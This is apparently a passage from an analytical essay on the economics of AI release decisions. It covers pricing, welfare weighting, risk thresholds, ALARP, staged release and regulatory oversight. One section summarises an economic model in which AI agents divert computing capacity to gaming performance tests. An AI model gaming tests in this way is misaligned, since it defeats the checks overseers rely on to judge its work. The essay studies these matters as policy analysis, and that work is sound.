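The last company starts with a high price for AI that competes with low-paid workers, then cuts it as they find other work. The model assumes that 4% of the affected workers move each year, so half would still be in the job after 17 years. A planner with the same concerns about welfare and wages but no need for profit would set the price at most about 7% above cost at launch, and eventually at cost.

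Concern for equality changes these prices very little. It adds 0.1 percentage points to the markup on AI that replaces the lowest-paid work, partly because low-paid workers don't always live in poor households. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no earnings to lose.

Lehr and Restrepo's weights are also mild. They come from estimates of the values implied by the US tax system, under which a dollar for the poorest households counts only about 1.6 times as much as one for the richest. With η = 1, a dollar counts ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the income. Making the weights differ from the average by ten times as much raises the markup for the lowest-paid jobs by only about one percentage point, which supports the explanation based on households. But the data cover only the United States, so the model leaves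 out workers abroad who earn $8,000 a year.

The case for low prices also depends on sellers having market power. When several sellers compete, prices are already close to cost, so cutting them further helps users less and the harm to workers matters more. The market for today's leading models is closer to this than to a monopoly. Lehr and Restrepo also limit their conclusions to AI that poses no existential risk, so their prices can't be used to decide whether to release a model that might pose one.

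### Three effects that investors leave out

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, includes a shared danger. In this model, firms install AI agents that divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to tasks such as gaming a performance test. The more capacity they divert, the likelier a disaster that destroys part of the whole economy's output. Pinter compares what an extra unit of AI capacity is worth to its owner with what it is worth to society, and splits the gap into three wedges:

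social gain − private gain = price wedge + incentive wedge + direct-risk wedge

The price wedge arises because each firm treats wages as fixed. When every firm adds AI, they all want more workers to go with it, so wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, so the agents divert more capacity. The incentive wedge arises because a higher chance of disaster makes future profits less certain, which also encourages diversion. The direct-risk wedge is the expected loss from the disaster itself.

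In the basic model, all three wedges are negative if the feedback from risk to diversion is not too strong. In Pinter's numerical example, the last unit of capacity that firms install takes away 0.200 units of well-being and gives society only 0.141 in return. Welfare would be highest with 14% less capacity.

The answer can change with two industries. Suppose AI makes both software and devices, and the software agents divert far more capacity from useful work than the device agents do. Expanding AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which draws software agents back to useful work. In Pinter's example, a small expansion of this kind raises welfare, and about 94% of the gain comes from the price wedge. A small charge on AI capacity in the software industry also raises welfare, but the same charge in the device industry lowers it.

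The wedges show what an analyst would miss by valuing AI at fixed prices and a fixed level of risk. But they describe a change by a whole industry, and a single release might hardly affect wages. Pinter's model also treats all households as one, so equity weights have no effect in it. Weighting households differently could move the two models' results in opposite directions, because more AI raises wages in Pinter's model and lowers the wages of exposed workers in Lehr and Restrepo's.

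### Comparing well-being between people

Some economists reject social welfare functions because they don't think anyone can compare well-being between people. Suppose a release raises one person's well-being score from 5 to 8 and lowers another's from 6 to 4. The total rises by 1. If all the second person's scores were multiplied by ten, they would describe that person's preferences just as well, but the total would fall by 17. The total can't be used to judge whether the release is better than no release unless both people's scores are on the same scale.

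Adler replies that people make such comparisons all the time. Almost everyone would agree that losing $1,000 hurts a cleaner more than a billionaire. To build a common scale, an analyst could give two reference lives the same scores for everyone, such as 0 for bare subsistence and 100 for a comfortable life. If someone is indifferent between a third life and a gamble with an 80% chance of the comfortable life and a 20% chance of subsistence, the third life scores 80 for them. *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021) likewise bases a person's score on their circumstances and preferences. If a release changes those preferences, the analyst must also decide which ones to use.

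Choosing the reference lives is still an ethical judgement, and it can affect the result. In the $60bn example with η = 1, a prioritarian who takes the square root of wellbeing needs to know how well off each group is to begin with, which depends on which life scores zero. If that is a life on $500 a year, the poorer group's loss counts as about $68bn and the release fails. If it is a life on $10 a year, the loss counts as about $58bn and the release passes.

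Adding up unweighted dollars also involves a comparison between people, since it counts a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Without some such comparison, a regulator could approve only Pareto improvements, which make at least one person better off and no one worse off.

### Judging a risk before or after it resolves

Prioritarians also have to decide whether to apply *g* to each person's expected well-being or to the well-being they end up with. In an example like one Adler discusses, a coin toss would leave one of two people at 70 and the other at 30, while a safe option would leave both at 49.

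| | Coin toss | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| Expected well-being of each person | 50 | 49 |
| Sum of square roots of expected well-being | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Sum of square roots of final well-being | 13.8 | 14.0 |

Both people would do better on average with the coin toss, so someone judging before the toss would favour it. But whichever way the coin lands, a prioritarian would consider the outcome worse than the safe one. Every social welfare function that prefers a more equal division of the same total well-being faces this conflict. Utilitarians avoid it because they prefer the coin toss whether they judge before or after the toss.

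Adler favours judging final outcomes, because an option that is certain to turn out better must be better. That seems right when a release would ruin some of its users and nobody knows in advance which ones, but less clearly right when everyone shares the same fate. Suppose everyone's well-being is 50, and an AI would either raise it to 60 or kill them all, which scores zero. Taking the square root of each person's expected well-being allows a chance of extinction of up to 16.7%, the same as a utilitarian would accept. Taking the square root of final well-being instead allows only 8.7%.

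Everyone is equally well off in both outcomes, so concern for equality does not explain the lower limit. A third method avoids this side effect. For each outcome, it finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels. It gives a limit of 16.7% here and still ranks the safe option above the coin toss. However, the well-being of people the release does not affect can change the ranking, so analysts would need to know that too. The growth models that treat society as one representative person leave out this choice of method.

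### People who may never exist

Adler's basic method assumes that the same people exist in every outcome, but extinction would prevent future people from existing. Suppose extinction would take 35 points of lifetime well-being from each of the 8 billion people alive and prevent ten future generations of 8 billion people, each person with a lifetime well-being score of 70. A critical level is the score above which adding a person makes the world better.

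| Who counts | Loss from extinction, in billions of points |
|---|---|
| Living people only | 280 |
| Everyone, with a critical level of 0 | 5,880 |
| Everyone, with a critical level of 50 | 1,880 |
| Everyone, with a critical level of 80 | −520 |

If everyone counts and the critical level is 0, extinction is 21 times as bad as it is if only the living count, so the acceptable risk is 21 times lower. With a critical level of 80, extinction would be an improvement, because future people's lives would fall below that level. Few people would accept this about lives that future people would be glad to have, which is a strong reason to reject a critical level that high. Choosing between the other rows is harder, and data on prices or incomes can't settle it.

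Dollar totals based on VSL have the same gap, but it is a much smaller problem for most releases. A catastrophe that killed 10 million people would change who is born later, but it would not necessarily greatly change how many people ever live, so a regulator could compare its harm with other losses without first deciding how to count future generations.

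## Should a comparison of totals decide a release?

Weighted dollars, indexes and social welfare functions each produce a total for every release option. Someone still has to decide whether to choose the option with the best total, or whether another rule should limit or replace the comparison.

### The price behind every decision

In the invented release, withholding the model gives up $55bn of users' gains, net of misuse losses. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, withholding also saves 10,000 lives on average. A developer that weighs only these two things in effect values each life at less than $5.5m if it releases the model, and at more if it withholds it. Defenders of totals argue that people make this trade whether or not they state a dollar value for a life, so they should state it.

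A written price can expose inconsistent decisions. Suppose a developer pays $100m for a biological safeguard that saves 5 lives on average, but rejects a $20m cybersecurity safeguard that would save 10. Choosing the cybersecurity safeguard instead would save 5 more lives and $80m. In 1986 John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, published a table in which the cost per life saved by US regulations ranged from $100,000 to $72bn. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling later showed that much of this spread came from Morrall's adjustments, such as discounting future lives, and that some of the most expensive rules had never taken effect.

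Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, argues that comparing totals helps correct intuition. People worry most about vivid or recent dangers and tend to overlook the harm that a precaution can do. An analyst who adds up both sides must count patients who wait longer for a treatment as well as victims of an attack. Pricing a neglected danger can also draw attention to it, as when Jones priced the risk of extinction from AI.

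The argument from implied prices does not cover every decision, though. Someone who refuses to release a model because the people at risk never agreed to it has not put a price on their lives.

### Harm without consent

Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman made the best-known case against totals in their 2004 book *Priceless*. They argue that lives, health and nature are not goods for sale, that it matters who imposes a risk on whom, and that analysts tend to leave out whatever they cannot price. With Rachel Massey, they later argued that cost-benefit analysis would have opposed taking lead out of petrol in the early 1970s, when nobody could yet quantify the damage to children. By 1985 better data existed, and the EPA's analysis found that the benefits of a much stricter lead limit far exceeded the costs. The example therefore supports both critics and defenders of cost-benefit analysis.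 The evidence about a new kind of AI model is closer to what was available about lead in the early 1970s.

The compensation test treats consent as something money can buy. In theory, each person on Earth would receive $1.25 for the added risk from the hypothetical release, but nobody asks them or pays them. Requiring everyone's consent would be far too strict, since it would also rule out driving. But drivers impose similar risks on each other and share the benefits of roads, while a farmer without internet access bears the risk of the release and may gain nothing from it.

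Elected governments could consent on people's behalf, but one government's approval would leave out most of the people at risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls for democratic deliberation about how much harm to human life is acceptable, and notes that global governance efforts have not produced agreement on risk tolerances for AI.

A single total can also hide how much it depends on the analyst's judgement. If the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the net value of the invented release could be anywhere from +$54bn to −$45bn. Reporting only "+$45bn" would present the analyst's choice of probability as a finding.

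### A fixed limit on risk

A regulator could instead set a limit on risk. It would consider benefits when choosing the limit, but not when deciding whether a particular model meets it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung review such limits in other industries in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

Many regulators cap each person's yearly risk of death at 1 in 1 million. The hypothetical release passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. It narrowly fails if the chance is 1 in 1,000, which exposes each person to a risk of 1 in 800,000. Because the danger is spread over everyone alive, a cap on each person's risk would still allow up to a 1-in-1,250 chance each year of killing 10 million people.

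Regulators also cap the chance of a single accident that kills many people. For 1,000 deaths, the caps range from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The catastrophe in the invented release would kill 10,000 times as many people, and even at 1 in 10,000 it is 100 times as likely as the most lenient cap allows. Dutch nuclear rules reduce the permitted chance a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. Extending that formula to 10 million deaths gives a limit of 1 in 100 quadrillion a year, and no developer could show that its model meets it. Copying these caps for AI would be a mistake, because regulators wrote them for things like single plants and tunnels, whose benefits are much smaller.

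The effect of a risk limit depends on its level and on whether it covers each hazard separately or all of them together. If a regulator allowed a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe separately for biology, hacking and loss of control, a model could pass all three tests with a total risk of almost 3 in 10,000. US regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast from rocket launches, but later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

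Koessler and colleagues want companies to set risk limits, but not to base release decisions on those limits alone, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They would mainly use the limits to choose capability thresholds. Analysts would work out how capable a model must be before its risk exceeds the limit, and developers would then test for that capability. Capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates, though a threshold is only as reliable as the analysis linking capability to risk.

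### As low as reasonably practicable

Many industries combine a fixed limit with a duty to reduce risk further. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1 million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

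At a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the hypothetical release falls in the middle band, and restricting the model to vetted firms costs only $4m per life saved, so ALARP would require it. At 1 in 10,000, restriction costs four times as much as the lives it saves are worth. The individual risk at that level is low enough to be broadly acceptable, but a regulator worried about mass deaths might still apply ALARP. In British practice, the threshold for "grossly disproportionate" has ranged from about 2 to 10 times the benefits, so ALARP might or might not require the restriction.

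ALARP would also require cheap improvements that a developer could miss in a yes-or-no comparison. If a $500m filter halved the 1-in-10,000 risk without affecting users, it would save lives worth $5bn. The release has a net value of +$45bn without the filter, so a developer that only asked whether the total was positive could leave it out. A developer that compared the totals for every option, including release with the filter, would add it.

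### What would have to be true

Break-even analysis keeps the dollar figures but avoids choosing a single probability. Comparing all three release options gives more useful ranges than comparing full release with withholding:

| Chance of catastrophe under full release | Option with the highest total |
|---|---|
| Below 4 in 10,000 | Full release |
| 4 to 19 in 10,000 | Vetted firms only |
| Above 19 in 10,000 | Withhold |

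If reviewers agree only that the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, they can still rule out withholding the model. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, restricting the model loses $27bn compared with full release, and if it is 1 in 1,000, full release loses $54bn compared with restriction. Restriction therefore has the lower expected loss unless the lower probability is at least twice as likely as the higher one.

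Sunstein goes further in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) and accepts that choosing the option with the least bad worst case can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities. That rule would favour withholding the model, unless withholding it could also end in a disaster that the model would have helped prevent.

The same reasoning works for safety measures. In an October 2025 report for RAND, a research organisation, Jackson and Frelinger ask what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. They used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct AI scenarios with costs ranging from millions to billions of dollars or more, as Jackson recounts in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026).

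Suppose a monitoring programme costs $100m a year and is meant to prevent a $10bn accident. It pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of the accident by at least 1 percentage point. If that chance is 5% without the programme, the programme must prevent at least one in five such accidents. Engineers can use test results to argue about that figure, which is easier than arguing about whether AI is dangerous in general. For a $1 trillion disaster, the required cut is only 0.01 percentage points, but no realistic test could confirm such a small change.

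### Scoring options on several criteria

Multi-criteria analysis scores each option on several scales and combines the scores with weights. It can include things that have no accepted price, such as whether the people at risk had a say. This version uses only the three rows of the invented release, with 100 for the best option on each criterion and 0 for the worst:

| | Users' gains | Avoiding misuse | Avoiding catastrophe | Weighted score |
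|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 50% | 10% | 40% | |
| Full release | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Vetted firms only | 33 | 80 | 90 | 61 |
| Withhold | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Restriction scores highest by the same margin whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Each scale runs from the worst option to the best, however far apart they are, so the scores do not change. The weights therefore imply a value of $48m per life when the chance is 1 in 10,000 and $4.8m when it is 1 in 1,000.

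Careful practitioners avoid this by asking how much the difference between the worst and best option matters and setting the weights to match. If they value that difference in dollars, with each life at $10m, the method ranks the options exactly as cost-benefit analysis does. Its advantage is that it can include consent or fairness explicitly, though people then have to argue about how much they should count.

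### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a comparison of expected totals can favour irreversible choices too much. If a decision-maker will learn more later, an option that keeps choices open has extra value. An analyst who replaces each unknown with its average and decides once will miss that value.

Suppose the invented model is equally likely to carry a 1-in-10,000 or a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and the developer plans to publish its files, which nobody could take back. Full release is then worth +$45bn or −$45bn a year, and restricted release +$18bn or +$9bn. A year of restricted use would reveal which risk is the true one. Over two years, without discounting, the expected values are:

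| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the files now | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Withhold | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Vetted firms only, both years | $13.5bn | $13.5bn | $27bn |
| Vetted firms first, then decide | $13.5bn | $27bn | $40.5bn |

The staged release beats both publication and refusal by $40.5bn. Of that, $27bn arises because restriction is the better policy on average, and the remaining $13.5bn is the value of learning. In the second year, the developer publishes the files if the risk is low, for a gain of $45bn, and otherwise keeps the model restricted, for a gain of $9bn.

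The learning has to be fairly reliable. If the year of restricted use gives the right answer 80% of the time, its value falls to $5.4bn. If the answer is right less than two-thirds of the time, the year has no value, because restriction would remain the better choice whatever the result. The developer would learn almost nothing about a 1-in-1,000 risk from a year without a catastrophe, so it would have to measure the steps that lead to one, such as how often people get past the safeguards.

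If the developer kept the model on its own servers, it could release the model to everyone, learn from a year of use, and then restrict access if necessary. That would be worth $27bn, compared with nothing for publishing the files. The reasoning therefore supports caution about publishing files more than caution about releases in general.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since patients may die before a treatment arrives. Economists who applied the argument to climate policy found the same problem, because money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered. Preparing to slow down later is often cheaper than slowing down now. The think tank IFP took this view in 2026 when it assessed proposals to create the option of controlling the pace of automated AI research. It concluded that some preparation was worthwhile despite substantial uncertainty, partly because a backlash against AI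 might otherwise produce poorly reasoned measures.

Delaying a release can increase its net benefit even if nobody learns anything about catastrophes. Jackson expects frequent, moderately costly AI accidents, and argues that countries and firms should maximise AI's benefits minus the cost of those accidents. Suppose a model released today would net $30bn a year after accident costs, but a year's work on reliability would raise that to $45bn. The delayed release's total net benefit would catch up by the end of the third year. Few models stay in use that long, so the delay would make sense mainly if the improvements carried over to later models.

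### When every developer passes

Using the same baseline for benefits and risks corrected the result in the earlier example with ten developers, but it does not always help. Suppose ten developers are about to release near-identical models, any one of which would give attackers all the help they need. The chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 whether one model is available or all ten are. If each developer takes the other nine releases as given, its own release adds $1bn of benefits and no risk of catastrophe.

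All ten models pass a cost-benefit test, and they would also pass any limit on marginal risk. Together they produce $55bn of benefits and expected deaths valued at $100bn, a net loss of $45bn. Each developer's calculation is correct, but it covers only one model, and the danger depends on what all ten developers do. A regulator would have to compare the totals for the whole group or limit their combined risk. If restricting all ten together had the same effects as restricting the invented model, the group would go from a loss of $45bn to a gain of $9bn.

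A developer can fairly reply that holding back alone would change little. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, points out that once someone has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. In the example, a developer that holds back alone gives up $1bn of benefits without preventing any of the harm.

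The reply is weaker if restraint might influence others. If all ten developers held back, society would avoid the $45bn loss, so holding back is worthwhile if it has more than a 2.2% chance of persuading the other nine to do the same. A careful developer that drops out might also lose its influence over safety standards. If that raised the cost of holding back alone from $1bn to $10bn, the chance of persuading the others would have to exceed 18%. A developer could avoid most of this cost by promising to hold back only if its rivals do, provided that outsiders can check whether the rivals have held back.

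The reply also does not apply to the first developer to reach a new capability. Rivals may learn from its release what is possible and produce their own models sooner. By the figures above, postponing all ten releases by six months would be worth about $22.5bn, even if all of them eventually went ahead.

### Who does the sum?

A developer can gain from a release that harms society. Suppose it expects $6bn of profit, and a catastrophe would wipe out the company, which is worth $500bn. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the developer's expected loss is $0.5bn, so it expects to gain $5.5bn from a release that costs society $45bn.

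A company can also choose the inputs. If the 1-in-1,000 figure is the product of three uncertain steps, halving each one reduces the chance to 1 in 8,000 and changes the result from −$45bn to +$42.5bn. Each choice might look reasonable by itself. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step, so that nobody can adjust all of them to reach a preferred answer. They acknowledge that a fixed limit has a similar weakness. The limit stops a company from deciding afterwards that a high risk is acceptable, but gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate.

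Company policies provide few safeguards against this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry. The scores cover what companies have committed to in writing, not what they do.

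Publishing the assumptions behind a total would let outsiders recalculate it with their own probabilities. Some inputs, such as how a model helps with a biological weapon, are too dangerous to publish, so reviewers would need confidential access to them. Reviewers should also examine the benefits, because a developer can exaggerate them as easily as it can understate the risks.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that outside review of a company's own threshold is not enough. They object that Google alone decided where to set one of its thresholds, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. Food and drug companies do not have that freedom. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with a safety margin to allow for uncertainty.

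Regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. Their intelligence agencies may know more than developers do about who might attempt an attack, but regulators often know less about the models. The 24 US experts surveyed in early 2025 for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) expressed limited optimism about the feasibility of legal and policy measures. The laws that California and New York have since passed still leave release decisions to developers.

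Regulators have biases too. The public will blame an official for a disaster that followed an approval, but seldom for a treatment that arrived two years late because of a refusal. A regulator that blocks a release should therefore publish its own estimate of the harm the delay will cause, so that developers and patients can challenge a refusal as readily as others can challenge an approval.
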